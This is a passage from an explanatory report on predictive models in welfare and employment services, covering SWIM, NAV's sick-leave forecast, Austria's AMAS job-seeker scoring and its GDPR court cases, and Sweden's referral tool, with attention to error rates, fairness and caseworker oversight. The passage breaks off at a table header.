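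5. It finds the 50 past cases nearest to the predicted end point and checks what case managers did in them and when. Closer cases count for more. If all 50 were equally close and 15 had involved legal action, SWIM would give legal action a probability of 30%.

Ng and colleagues compared SWIM's forecasts with those of case managers on 2,932 test cases. For ordinary cases they used the manager's first estimate, and for serious ones the estimate made closest to the day when high-level management began. The average errors were:

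| Forecast | SWIM | SWIM without the alertness score | Case managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave, ordinary cases (days) | 9.7 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Sick leave, serious cases (days) | 107.4 | 121.4 | 154.9 |
| Permanent disability, ordinary cases (%) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Permanent disability, serious cases (%) | 1.33 | 1.36 | 2.10 |

SWIM was better at forecasting sick leave, with an error about 40% smaller in ordinary cases and 31% smaller in serious ones. Part of the improvement in serious cases came from the case managers' alertness score, and without it the improvement falls to about 22%. Even with the score, an average error of 107 days is large. If SWIM forecasts 200 days for a badly injured worker, she could easily be away for 100 or 300. The averages also don't show whether SWIM's forecasts tend to be too short or too long. A forecast that is too short is more dangerous if a manager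 relies on it to leave a case alone.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Ng and colleagues don't say exactly which fields the model received in the test, so readers can't be sure that it had no more information than the managers. The paper's list of inputs includes the total number of sick-leave days and the date the case closed, which nobody knows while a case is open. Their inclusion may be harmless, because an autoencoder learns by rebuilding its own inputs, and the equations suggest that for a new case the days elapsed so far replace the total. An error of 107 days also makes it unlikely that the model was given the answer.

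All the data came from one company, so the test doesn't show how SWIM would perform elsewhere. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the company's policies affect how it manages cases.

SWIM's suggested plans were much weaker than its forecasts. Ng and colleagues tested the plans on more than 3,000 cases and counted a suggested action as correct if SWIM gave it a probability above 40% and the case manager had taken it. Most plans were entirely correct in ordinary cases, which usually involve only one or two actions. In serious cases, where workers most need a good plan, accuracy fell to between 20% and 50%, and for legal action it was 28.65%. Some actions appeared fewer than 100 times in all the data. Ng and colleagues also suspect that their model can't properly separate serious cases from ordinary ones.

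Even a perfect score on this test would only mean that SWIM had reproduced the decisions of the company's managers. If they habitually waited too long before arranging lighter duties, SWIM's plans would include the same delay. Its forecasts estimate when someone will probably return to work under the company's usual management. Its plans reflect what managers chose for similar people, without testing whether those people would have done better with something else, so they don't show which service to choose. Ng and colleagues illustrate how a manager who gets an early warning could steer a case away from a legal dispute, but they didn't test whether this happens.

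When the paper appeared, case managers were using SWIM through a dashboard, and field tests were still to come. Ng and colleagues do not report how often managers overrode it, and they describe no way for an injured worker to have a wrong forecast corrected.

### Virginia: when the plan predicts the outcome

Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University used machine learning to study work among people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. *Promising Practices in the Frontiers of Quality Outcome Measurement* (Bogenschutz, Dinora and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. The data came from a 2018 national survey of people who use disability services, not from vocational rehabilitation records. The "individual service plan" in the survey is different from Ruth's Individualized Plan for Employment.

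The team sorted people into eight groups by their combination of paid work and day programmes, and used all the other survey answers to predict each person's group. The best method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their answers. The team trained the model on a random 80% of the people and tested it on the remaining 20%. The model put 92% of the training group in the right category, but only 82% of the test group.

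The 82% figure matters most, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many people were in the largest group. The test also used people from the same survey in the same year, so it was not an outside validation. The random split can't avoid bias from past data, although Bogenschutz and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If staff in 2018 rarely discussed work with people who had severe disabilities, that pattern is in both the 80% used for training and the 20% used for testing, and a model that has learned it will score well on the test.

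The strongest predictor was having an employment goal in the service plan, followed by volunteer experience and being able to make one's own daily choices. An employment goal may well help someone get a job, because staff then look for one. But the survey recorded the plan and the job at the same time, so some people may have had the goal because they were already working. Staff may also have written goals mainly for people they expected to succeed.

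This matters if an agency uses such a model to decide who gets help. For example, two offices might each have 100 clients who are equally able to work. Staff in the north office ask everyone about work and write an employment goal into every plan, and 30 clients find jobs. Staff in the south office do neither, and five clients find jobs. A model trained on both offices' records would predict a 30% chance of working for people with a goal and a 5% chance for people without one.

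The agency now offers job coaches only to people who score above 20%, so all the coaches go to the north office. The following year, about five people in the south office again find jobs, as the model predicted, and the agency adds these results to its training data. The forecast looks accurate each year, even though every low score in the south office results from a question that staff did not ask. A client would also find it hard to appeal, because showing that her plan contains no employment goal would only confirm that the model's data was correct.

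An agency could make better use of the same finding by searching for plans without an employment goal and having staff ask those clients whether they want to work. Bogenschutz and colleagues lean toward this approach, writing that "common-sense policy shifts" might improve employment. To test it, an agency could pick some offices at random, have their staff discuss work with every client, and compare employment rates with those at the other offices. This would measure the effect of the conversations, which the random forest can't do because it only estimates who was working in 2018.

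A model built on US vocational rehabilitation records would face the problem in another form. Every Individualized Plan for Employment names a job goal, so the model could not separate clients by whether they had one, but it could separate them by the services in their plans. Suppose counsellors had usually given people with multiple sclerosis a short course and no help after hiring, and many had then lost their jobs. The model might give Ruth a low score because of her diagnosis, even though the lack of help had caused the job losses. The federal case report gives an agency plenty of training data, but it can't show what would have happened to a client with different services.

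### Other models in Shanghai, London and Guangdong

For *Return-to-Work Predictions for Chinese Patients With Occupational Upper Extremity Injury* (2022), Bai, Zhang and colleagues assessed 163 people with work-related arm or hand injuries just before they left a rehabilitation hospital in Shanghai. A social worker telephoned them over the following year, and 107 (65.6%) went back to work for at least a month. The researchers collected the assessment data before they knew the outcome, so this design gives a real forecast.

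The best models had an AUC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. One of them, an ordinary logistic regression, used only how strongly the patient expected to return to work and how much weight the patient could carry at waist height. Encouragingly, this simple model did as well as more complicated ones. A counsellor could ask about expectations in a minute, although a pessimistic answer might reflect an employer's attitude more than the injury.

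Bai and colleagues also report an F1 score of about 0.82 for their best models. F1 combines the share of predicted returns that were correct with the share of actual returns that were predicted. If F1 refers to predicting a return, as seems likely, the models did only slightly better than predicting that all 163 people would go back to work, which would score 0.79. Bai and colleagues tested the models by repeatedly splitting the same patients into training and test groups, and had no patients from another hospital.

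They suggest matching services to the forecast, with strength and endurance training for people likely to return to their old jobs and supported employment or changed duties for the rest. They didn't test this approach, though it sounds reasonable. A person's forecast might be poor because she hasn't yet had the training.

A much larger study in London had weaker results. Bouliotis and colleagues examined 3,161 clients of Inspiring Families, a British employment programme for people whose families had complex problems such as crime or addiction. The contractor Serco ran the programme with the Department for Work and Pensions. Advisers recorded 61 yes-or-no facts about each client at the start, and 29% of the clients later found a first job. The researchers built models to predict how soon clients would find one.

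The models' performance was poor to moderate. Bouliotis and colleagues measured it with the concordance index, which resembles the AUC but also takes account of timing. The abstract gives a value of up to 0.71 for one machine-learning method, but the main results give about 0.6 for the same kind of method and 0.64 for a standard regression. Bouliotis and colleagues conclude that machine learning didn't predict substantially better than standard regression. They had no outside data, and they didn't validate the standard regressions at all. The results suggest that an agency with a long intake questionnaire and thousands of clients may still not get a useful forecast.

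Bouliotis and colleagues also found that reporting domestic abuse predicted finding work sooner, which they took as a sign that the programme responds well in emergencies. They may be right, but the prediction alone doesn't show that the programme helped, because everyone in the data was in it. Without a similar group outside the programme, nobody can tell whether it helped these people more or whether they had a stronger need to earn their own money quickly.

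The most recent study has by far the highest AUC. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based return to work predictive model* (Mai, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) describes a random forest for young and middle-aged dialysis patients in Guangdong, China, who had all worked before their illness. The researchers built the model with 565 patients at six hospitals and tested it on 203 patients at two hospitals in another city. The AUC in this outside test was 0.918 (95% confidence interval 0.873 to 0.963).

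The outside validation is a strength, even though both groups came from the same province. But the model estimates whether a patient is working now, not whether they will return to work, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge. They surveyed each patient once and counted anyone in paid work at that moment as having returned. One of the model's ten inputs is the patient's confidence about returning to work, and someone who already has a job will naturally be more confident. A counsellor can ask whether a client has a job today, but would want a model to predict whether a client who has just started dialysis will be working in a year. For that, the researchers would have to follow new patients over time, as Bai and colleagues did.

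None of these three studies estimates who would gain from a service or compares services for the same kind of client. The Shanghai study comes closer to what a counsellor needs than the dialysis study, although the dialysis model has the highest AUC (0.918, compared with 0.77 in the Shanghai study).

### Norway: the meeting in week 26

By the time a worker has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, Norway's welfare agency, NAV, must hold a meeting with the worker, the employer and the doctor or other professional who certified the leave, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to call the meeting. It suspected that it was holding too many pointless meetings and planned to inform this decision by using machine learning to predict whether the worker would still be on leave in week 26.

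NAV took the plan to a "sandbox" where the data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, gives organisations non-binding advice. The final report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), describes an early design for the caseworker's screen. It would show a recommendation, three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one, and the worker's and employer's views on having a meeting. The caseworker would make the decision.

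If the model wrongly predicts a quick recovery, someone who needs the meeting may not get one (an exclusion error). Four people may spend an hour in an unnecessary meeting if it wrongly predicts a long absence. In the report's discussion of fairness, which gives no rate for either error, NAV judged the missed meeting to be more serious. The law supports this judgment by making the meeting the default.

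The report also notes that a long absence doesn't always make a meeting useful. A pregnant woman may be on leave for months when there is clearly nothing to discuss, and the same may be true of someone moving from a partial disability pension towards a full one. Conversely, a worker who would probably return in week 25 might return in week 20 if the employer agreed at a meeting to lighter duties. NAV's model was designed to predict the length of absence, but the decision to hold a meeting depends on who would benefit from one.

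Datatilsynet concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using a forecast to support a caseworker's decision, but found it doubtful whether the law allowed NAV to train the model on the records of people who had been on sick leave in the past. Those records included diagnoses and free text from medical certificates, and the people in them would not benefit from the model. Without a legal basis for the training, NAV could not lawfully use the resulting model either. In its own summary, *NAV*, the regulator called for a clear basis in legislation before NAV developed the model further.

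The report also warned about relying on human review. A caseworker with many cases might accept every recommendation "on autopilot", and a new employee might find it especially hard to disagree. The decision would then be automatic in practice, even if NAV described it differently. The report recommended good training, explanations that caseworkers can understand, and routine checks on whether they still make the decisions themselves. It added that caseworkers who distrust the model might instead ignore it completely.

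NAV hoped eventually to automate the decision. According to the report, this was more acceptable when the decision was not to hold a meeting, because the worker could still ask for one. A worker who is summoned must attend, and could in the worst case lose sickness benefit for failing to do so. But the report noted that not everyone on sick leave has the resources to ask for a meeting. Someone with severe depression, for example, may need one more than most and be less likely to request it.

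It is unclear whether NAV ever used the forecast. According to the sandbox report, the tool was almost ready when NAV brought it to the regulator. In undated slides, NAV concluded that AI needs new legislation. According to the union NTL's *Møte i sentralt medbestemmelsesapparat (MBA) 27. februar 2024* (2024), NAV's managers still wanted to use AI, including to support decisions in benefit cases.

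*Digitale vurderinger i Nav* (Volckmar-Eeg, Nygaard and Andresen, 2024) describes a decision-support model designed only for research, to be tried out in focus groups with NAV caseworkers. These trials could show how caseworkers respond to a recommendation before any client depends on it.

The legal position may not have changed much. In December 2025 the government proposed amendments to sick leave laws, but Mondaq's *"Følg Eller Forklar"-prinsippet* (2026) describes them as dealing with the duties of employers and workers, such as adapting a job or temporarily doing other work. The amendments had not become a bill when the article appeared.

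Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen, has since found serious shortcomings in how NAV handles applications for sickness benefit and other health-related benefits. In its 2025–2026 audit, Riksrevisjonen urged the ministry to do more to help NAV identify which people need follow-up during sick leave. NAV still had trouble with this four years after the sandbox, although its forecast was meant to help. Riksrevisjonen also called for NAV to find and deal with weaknesses in its automated processing of sickness benefit.

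## Austria's scoring of job seekers

Norway's welfare agency took its forecast to its regulator before caseworkers relied on it. Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) had already piloted its system and set a date for nationwide use when the Austrian regulator stepped in. The AMS serves all job seekers, not only disabled people, but its system treated a health problem as a sign that someone would struggle to find work. The legal dispute lasted five years and was about whether the person with the final say really makes the decision, which matters for any tool that gives staff a score.

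### From ten facts to a forecast

The AMS called its system the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), or "labour market opportunities assistance system". It began developing AMAS in 2016 and planned to require all caseworkers to use it from 1 January 2021. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairment, caring responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's current case with the AMS. AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

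AMAS used these facts to make two forecasts, which are described in an evaluation of the system, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025). The short-term forecast was the probability that a person would work for at least 90 days in the seven months after registering. The long-term forecast was the probability that they would work for at least 180 days within 24 months. Someone who found a job, lost it after three months and came back to the AMS would therefore count as a short-term success.

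The AMS has not fully disclosed how it calculated these probabilities. It used a form of stratification, which generally means grouping past job seekers with similar characteristics and counting how many in each group found work. To explain the system, it published a simplified version as a logistic regression, which adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

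The version for young adults shows what a health problem does to a score. Everyone starts at −0.30. A man of 22 gets 0.29 for his age and 1.10 for a vocational qualification. If he has a service occupation, no earlier claims or AMS support, and lives in the type of region with the best prospects, nothing else changes his total of 1.09, which gives a 75% chance of finding work. A health impairment takes off 0.82 and reduces his chance to 57%. (A small further deduction for the stage of his case would not change his group in either situation. A footnote in the evaluation describes the points as base-10 logarithms, which would make every effect more than twice as large, but their size suggests that this is a slip.)

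This version scores a health impairment only as present or absent. Ruth's multiple sclerosis and another cook's bad knee would lower their scores by the same number of points, although one may rule out far more jobs than the other.

### Three groups and the help for each

AMAS used two cut-offs to sort job seekers into three groups:

| Group | Rule | What the AMS planned to offer |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | Short-term forecast above 66% | Quick placement in a job, with fewer support measures |
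| Medium chances | Everyone else | Intensive support, with access to every measure |
| Low chances | Long-term forecast below 25% | Most measures, but no expensive specialised training |

Accounts differ on what support the lowest group would have received. Achterhold and colleagues write that the AMS would have passed these people on to outside providers and given them no support measures of its own. But the Federal Administrative Court found in 2025 that they would have kept 90–95% of the measures and lost only the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land, a data protection trade publication. The court's finding deserves more weight because the court had to establish how the AMS meant to use the groups and heard both parties. The AMS may still have planned to send many of these people to outside providers for advice.

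However, the percentage could mislead because it appears to count kinds of support rather than money or places, and the missing 5–10% includes some of the most valuable help. Someone who can no longer do her old job may need a long, costly course much more than another workshop on writing applications.

The AMS wanted to direct support to the people who would benefit most and assumed that most of them were in the middle group. This was reasonable, since some people find work without help and others may not find it even with help. But AMAS, like the models in Hong Kong and Virginia, predicted who would work, not who would gain from help, so a low predicted chance of work was a poor reason to deny someone a course.

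### A test on young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues tested AMAS on 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna between April and September 2014. The data came from a survey linked to official employment records. AMAS did not exist in 2014, so the researchers used the published points for young adults to calculate the score each person would have received. They held out 30% of the sample, about 203 people, to test the system and used the rest to train other models for comparison.

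AMAS had an AUC of 0.65, so it ranked young people only moderately better than guessing. At the 66% cut-off, its accuracy was 0.67. Its precision was 0.50, meaning that half the people it predicted would find work did so. Its recall was 0.15, meaning that it identified only 15% of those who found work. For 100 young job seekers, these rates work out roughly as follows:

| AMAS forecast | Found work | Did not find work | Total |
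|---|---|---|---|
| High chances, fewer support measures | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lower chances, support | 28 | 62 | 90 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The five people who AMAS wrongly predicted would find work are exclusion errors, and the 28 who would have received support but found work anyway are inclusion errors. AMAS would have classified the other 67 correctly.

Predicting "no job" for all 100 would also have been right 67 times, with 33 inclusion errors instead of 28 and no exclusion errors. AMAS would have saved the AMS very little money on these young people, because it would have excluded only ten in every 100, five of whom needed help.

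The AMS set the cut-off at 66% rather than the more usual 50%. This favoured job seekers, because a lower cut-off would have saved more but left more people without support. Even so, half of those above the cut-off did not find work, although the AMS's own documentation had reported a precision of 73%. The difference may come from the age group, the city or the year, but it shows why an agency should test a model separately on each group it will affect.

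Only about ten of the 203 people in the test counted as exclusion errors, so a few different cases could have changed the rate noticeably. The labour market has also changed since 2014. The test could not cover the lowest group, because the AMS did not allow caseworkers to send young adults to outside providers and so did not apply the long-term forecast to them. The evaluation therefore gives no error rate for the people who stood to lose expensive training.

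The researchers also had to approximate some inputs. They took health impairment from a survey question about problems in daily life and used the number of children to represent caring responsibilities. If the footnote about base-10 logarithms is correct and they put those values into the usual formula without converting them, too few people would have scored above 66%. This error would make the recall too low but wouldn't affect the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same.

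Caseworkers were also supporting some of these young people already, so the table counts anyone who found work because of a course as someone who did not need it. Achterhold and colleagues point out that the AMS's forecasts also assumed job seekers would get the usual support. An agency that withdrew support from everyone above 66% could therefore make its forecasts wrong.

### How a higher score worked against women

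AMAS became controversial soon after the AMS introduced it in 2018. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* summarises critics' objections that women, disabled people and people over 30 received fewer points, and that women with children lost points while men with children did not. The published model supported much of this criticism. Achterhold and colleagues confirm that the main version lowered the short-term forecast for women and for people from outside the EU, and that AMAS counted caring responsibilities only for women.

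In the Vienna test, however, nearly all the exclusion errors were women whom AMAS had rated too highly. The version for young adults gave women 0.20 extra points, a small bonus that can matter close to the cut-off. A man of 22 with a vocational qualification and a production job, in a region that lowers his score by 0.40 points, has a 65% forecast and gets support. A woman with the same record has a 69% forecast and goes into the high group, where she gets less support. If she has a child, she loses 1.05 points and falls well below the cut-off.

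About 39% of the young women in the sample found work, compared with about 30% of the young men, a gap of nine percentage points. AMAS put about 21% of the women but only 2% of the men in the high group, a gap of 19 points. The bonus probably doesn't fully explain the wider gap, because the women may also have differed from the men in education or occupation.

The errors differed even more between women and men. Among those who did not find work, AMAS would have put roughly 19% of women and close to 0% of men in the high group. (These shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates in the evaluation.) AMAS also made more inclusion errors among men, who would more often have received support they did not need.

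The critics' and the evaluation's findings are compatible because they concern different versions of AMAS, and because a lower score can help or harm a person depending on which cut-off she is near. A woman gains support if her forecast falls from 70% to 60%, but loses the chance of specialised training if her long-term forecast falls from 30% to 20%. Ruth would lose points for being a woman, for being over 30 and for having a health impairment. The critics' concern applies to someone in her position, while a childless woman of 22 was more at risk from a forecast that was too high.

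Women's advantage in the sample may also have been smaller than it looks. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that women may have taken more short-term jobs. Three months of seasonal work would count as a success in the data, so a model trained on that data would direct support away from women who would soon be unemployed again.

The researchers did not compare error rates for people with and without health impairments, which would have been the most useful comparison for vocational rehabilitation. They cite Desiere and Struyven's study of a similar tool at the Flemish employment service. That tool was more likely to predict long-term unemployment for disabled people, older people and people of non-Belgian origin. It was more accurate overall than a simple rule, but its error rates differed more between groups.

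### Fairness measures and bias correction

Whether a model treats women and men fairly depends partly on the measure of fairness. Statistical parity requires the model to put the same share of each group above the cut-off. Equalised odds requires equal error rates. The model should correctly identify the same share of women and men among people who find work, and wrongly exclude the same share of each among people who do not.

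When women and men find work at different rates, a useful model can't give them both equal error rates and equal shares in the high group. Suppose a model has equal error rates, putting half of the women and men who will find work in the high group, along with a tenth of those who won't. If 39 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men find work, the model puts about 26 women and 22 men in the high group. Making those numbers equal would make the error rates unequal. For a service that wants to reach everyone who needs help, the share of people in need whom the model excludes is the more relevant comparison.

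Achterhold and colleagues tried several corrections. Since they could not retrain AMAS, they applied most of these to a standard logistic regression trained on the Vienna data:

- Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. Men who found work counted for 1.15 cases each and women who found work for 0.85, so that gender and finding work were no longer linked in the training data.
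- Re-encoding (the researchers call it "learning fair representations") converts each person's data into a new form that hides gender but keeps as much other information as possible.
- A fairness constraint limits the link between gender and the forecast while the model is learning.
- Adjusting the predictions leaves the model alone and changes some of its finished forecasts, with different rules for women and men, until the error rates nearly match.

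The results show what each correction did to people who needed help:

| Model | Accuracy | People in need whom the model excluded | Gap between women and men in that share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 7% | 19 |
| AMAS with adjusted predictions | 64% | 11% | 4 |
| Standard regression | 69% | 13% | 23 |
| Regression with reweighing | 66% | 11% | 9 |
| Regression with re-encoding | 64% | 19% | 6 |
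| Regression with a fairness constraint | 66% | 13% | 0 |
| Regression with adjusted predictions | 65% | 17% | 3 |

Achterhold and colleagues consider the corrections promising because every one narrowed the gap and accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. However, the third column shows that adjusting the AMAS predictions, which reduced the gap from 19 points to four, also raised the share of people in need who missed out on help from 7% to 11%. The reported rates imply that this share fell from about 19% to 13% for women and rose from almost zero to about 10% for men.

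Reweighing did better, reducing both the gap and the exclusion errors of the standard regression. However, it also recognised fewer of the people who would find work, and so gave more support to people who didn't need it. The test included too few people to justify choosing a method on these figures alone, and none of the corrections would have made the forecasts good. The researchers conclude that AMAS did not predict well enough for use in practice, and they see bias correction as only one part of a remedy.

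The standard regression was also the most accurate model in the table, but it excluded almost twice the share of people in need that AMAS did.

### The ban and the right in Article 22

On 16 August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued, without relying on error rates, that the law on the AMS described the service's tasks only in general terms. Profiling produced new information about a person, and the authority thought that a law should authorise this explicitly.

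The authority also relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if three conditions hold:

1. Someone has made a decision about them, in a broad sense that can include calculating a score.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

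Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The prohibition applies even if the person doesn't invoke the right. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health information AMAS used.

The AMS replied that its caseworkers always had the final say. The authority accepted that the AMS's internal guidelines provided for this, but argued that they did not legally bind the AMS and that outsiders could not review them. It also pointed to shorter consultations, which could lead caseworkers to adopt scores routinely.

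The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that the existing law allowed the AMS to assess people's chances of finding work and that a computer could do this with the same data as a caseworker. It interpreted Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. If busy caseworkers copied the score, the court saw this as a matter of how the AMS enforced its rules, which did not affect whether the system was lawful. The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

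### A German credit score changes the question

While that appeal was pending, the EU's Court of Justice was considering a German case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to banks. SCHUFA argued in effect that it made no decisions, because the bank chose whether to lend. But the German court had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

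On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's action depended heavily on the score. Otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant the protection of Article 22, because the agency could say that it had only prepared the decision and the bank could say that a human had made it. The applicant might also be unable to find out how the score worked, because the bank usually wouldn't know.

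The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had waited for this ruling and applied it to AMAS two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the AMS that existing law was clear enough for the service to use the listed personal data, including health data that affected a person's ability to work, to assess job prospects. But it rejected the lower court's narrow view of Article 22, holding that a caseworker's formal power to make the final decision did not by itself rule out a prohibited automated decision. The AMAS score could count as one if it largely determined a person's group and the group significantly affected that person.

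The judges left open whether the score had this influence, because the lower court had not established how caseworkers would use it and how much weight they would give to other information. They annulled the 2020 judgment and sent the case back for an oral hearing on these points. The judges found no provision in the AMS's governing law that permitted an automated decision of this kind, so if the score was decisive, the AMS would need another legal basis or would have to stop using the score.

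This reasoning matters outside Austria too. An agency can't avoid Article 22 merely by having a person click "approve". It has to consider what that person knows, how much time she has and how often she disagrees with the algorithm.

### The caseworker's role in the 2025 judgment

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining the caseworker's role. It found that caseworkers took a substantive part in the assessment and that AMAS did not breach Article 22. PPC Land's account of the judgment describes the main safeguards:

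- A caseworker had to interview the job seeker before assessing her chances.
- Caseworkers were free to change a score and had to do so when their own assessment differed from it.
- After a caseworker changed a score, AMAS could not overwrite the change.
- The screen explained why AMAS had put someone in a group, and each regional office had an AMAS specialist who could check a doubtful result.
- Training told caseworkers to consider what AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
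- Offices tracked how often caseworkers changed scores, so that managers could intervene if someone accepted them routinely.
- Caseworkers had to record a job seeker's disagreement and explain their reasons, and each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

Several of these safeguards addressed weaknesses in the model. For example, AMAS recognised only three levels of education, so it could not distinguish someone who had completed an apprenticeship from someone who had also earned a technical certificate that local employers wanted. A caseworker could learn about the certificate in the interview. She could also learn that Ruth can work well in the mornings, which a yes-or-no entry for health impairment does not show.

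The data protection authority answered that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, citing expert reports. But the court saw no indication that caseworkers would simply follow the score despite the AMS's guidelines and controls.

The court had good grounds to treat the safeguards as more than a formality. A caseworker who must interview the job seeker, can see the reasons for a score and can change it permanently has much more power than one who can only confirm it. But rules and training show what caseworkers should do, not whether they would do it in a short appointment. Studies from other employment services, discussed later, offer better evidence on that. PPC Land gives no figure for how often caseworkers in the pilot changed a score.

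Even that figure would be hard to interpret. If caseworkers changed 3% of scores, they might have copied the rest or agreed with them after careful thought. The AMS could have learned more by asking caseworkers to record their own assessment of some job seekers before seeing the AMAS score. If their assessments then moved towards the score, the AMS could have checked whether the changes made them more accurate.

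The safeguards also relied on the job seeker to contradict the person who could approve her course. Recording her disagreement would not change her group unless the caseworker or someone else acted on it. A young woman in the high group might not complain at all, because being told she has good prospects sounds like good news. In a legal analysis written before the final judgment, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) list transparency and procedural fairness among the rights that AMAS put at risk.

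Contesting the data would often do little good either. Achterhold and colleagues note that job seekers could do little to improve their scores. Ruth could correct a wrong entry for her education, but the entries for her age, gender and illness would be accurate. Her best argument would be that these facts are too little to judge her by, and only a caseworker willing to depart from the score could accept it.

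### A lawful system that no longer existed

The judgment came too late to save AMAS. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said the service had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 because the ban covered storing the data as well as using it. The AMS did not win its first court case until that December. It lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. PPC Land writes that a voluntary pilot continued during the dispute, but Kopf's account is more credible, since he ran the service and the AMS could hardly have continued a pilot with a system it had deleted.

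Kopf regarded the judgment as proof that the AMS had acted lawfully, and he complained that public prejudgment had damaged trust in institutions. He also ruled out reviving AMAS, saying that too much time had passed and that the AMS would probably use AI today rather than regression calculations. The AMS is continuing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services in other countries.

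Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. It adds that the decision supports the continued use of AMAS with human oversight, but in practice there was no system left to use.

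A successor system might have a different legal basis. In *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), published in April 2026, the digital rights group epicenter.works commented on a draft Austrian law that would expressly permit and regulate automated systems in public administration, and welcomed a legal framework in principle. If such a law covered the AMS and contained adequate safeguards, the service might be able to use a score that largely determined the result. The caseworker's independence would then be less important legally, but job seekers with wrong forecasts would need it just as much.

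The AMS was never able to use AMAS nationwide, so nobody knows whether its safeguards would have worked with thousands of job seekers and ordinary time pressure. The court could judge only the rules, the training and the planned controls, not whether managers would have acted on the monitoring data or whether caseworkers would still have questioned the scores after a year of daily use.

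## Sweden's tool for referring job seekers to services

Austria's employment service deleted its scoring system before caseworkers could use it nationwide. The Swedish Public Employment Service, Arbetsförmedlingen, has used a similar tool across the country since 2021, so researchers have been able to study its effect on real decisions. The tool is part of the agency's general service for job seekers, not its vocational rehabilitation. It recommends who should join Rusta och matcha ("Prepare and match"), a programme in which independent providers coach people and help them look for work.

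### From registration to referral

A job seeker registers online, gives details such as her age, education, desired occupation and any disability, and books a remote meeting with a caseworker. The tool combines her answers with the agency's records of earlier unemployment and with data on her postal area, such as its unemployment rate. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) describes the first version as a neural network that the agency trained on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years.

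Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, explains how that version turned 26 pieces of information into a recommendation. It added the predicted probability of finding full-time work within six months to the probability of finding part-time work, which gave a score from 0 to 1. It then compared the score with a cut-off that depended on how long the person had been unemployed. From September 2022 the cut-off was 0.2 for the first 180 days and rose after that. Someone with a score of 0.3 would at first have to search on her own, but could qualify for support once the cut-off rose above her score.

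The tool can give three results:

| Result | What normally follows |
|---|---|
| Too close to the labour market | She searches mostly on her own, with digital services |
| Suitable for Rusta och matcha | She chooses a provider, and the result also sets her level of support |
| Needs in-depth support | The agency investigates further and may offer training, a language course or an assessment at a local office |

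A job seeker can therefore miss the programme because her prospects look too good or too poor. In 2022 most people could not get a recommendation for it until they had been unemployed for 250 days, a threshold that was lowered to 180 days in September. People with very low scores could get intensive support sooner, but for everyone else the agency gave up the main attraction of prediction, which is that it makes it possible to help people in their first weeks of unemployment.

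The agency can move the cut-offs to fit its budget and its targets for participant numbers. It also reversed some recommendations at random when a score was close to a cut-off, so that it could later measure the support's effect. Berman and colleagues found no published results from this.

The assessment also affects providers. In the tool's first version, a suitable job seeker was placed in one of three levels, which influenced how much the provider was paid. According to *Bättre matchning*, a report for the employers' confederation (Elmqvist, 2024), much of the payment depends on results. Since January 2025, Arbetsförmedlingen has also published star ratings of providers, based partly on estimates of each participant's chances from a statistical model like the one in the assessment tool. If the models overrate Ruth's chances because they miss how badly fatigue affects her, her provider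 may be paid less for her and also be rated lower when she doesn't find a job. The provider would then have less reason to spend time on her.

### Accuracy for disabled job seekers

Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* lists 16 kinds of data the tool uses, including a code for a disability that reduces a person's capacity to work. In the 2022 version, job seekers reported their own disability when they registered, and the agency could not verify it. If Ruth left out her multiple sclerosis for fear that employers would hear of it, the tool would assess her as if she had no disability.

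The agency measured the first version's accuracy on past cases. It counted "too close to the labour market" as correct if the person had a job six months later, and either of the other results as correct if they did not. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 57% for sorting people at random. Classifying everyone as needing support would have scored 82%, because most people were still unemployed after six months. The agency could not support everyone, so it set the cut-offs to exclude many people who would not find work.

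The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Accuracy of random sorting | Exclusion errors among people still unemployed | Inclusion errors among people who found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
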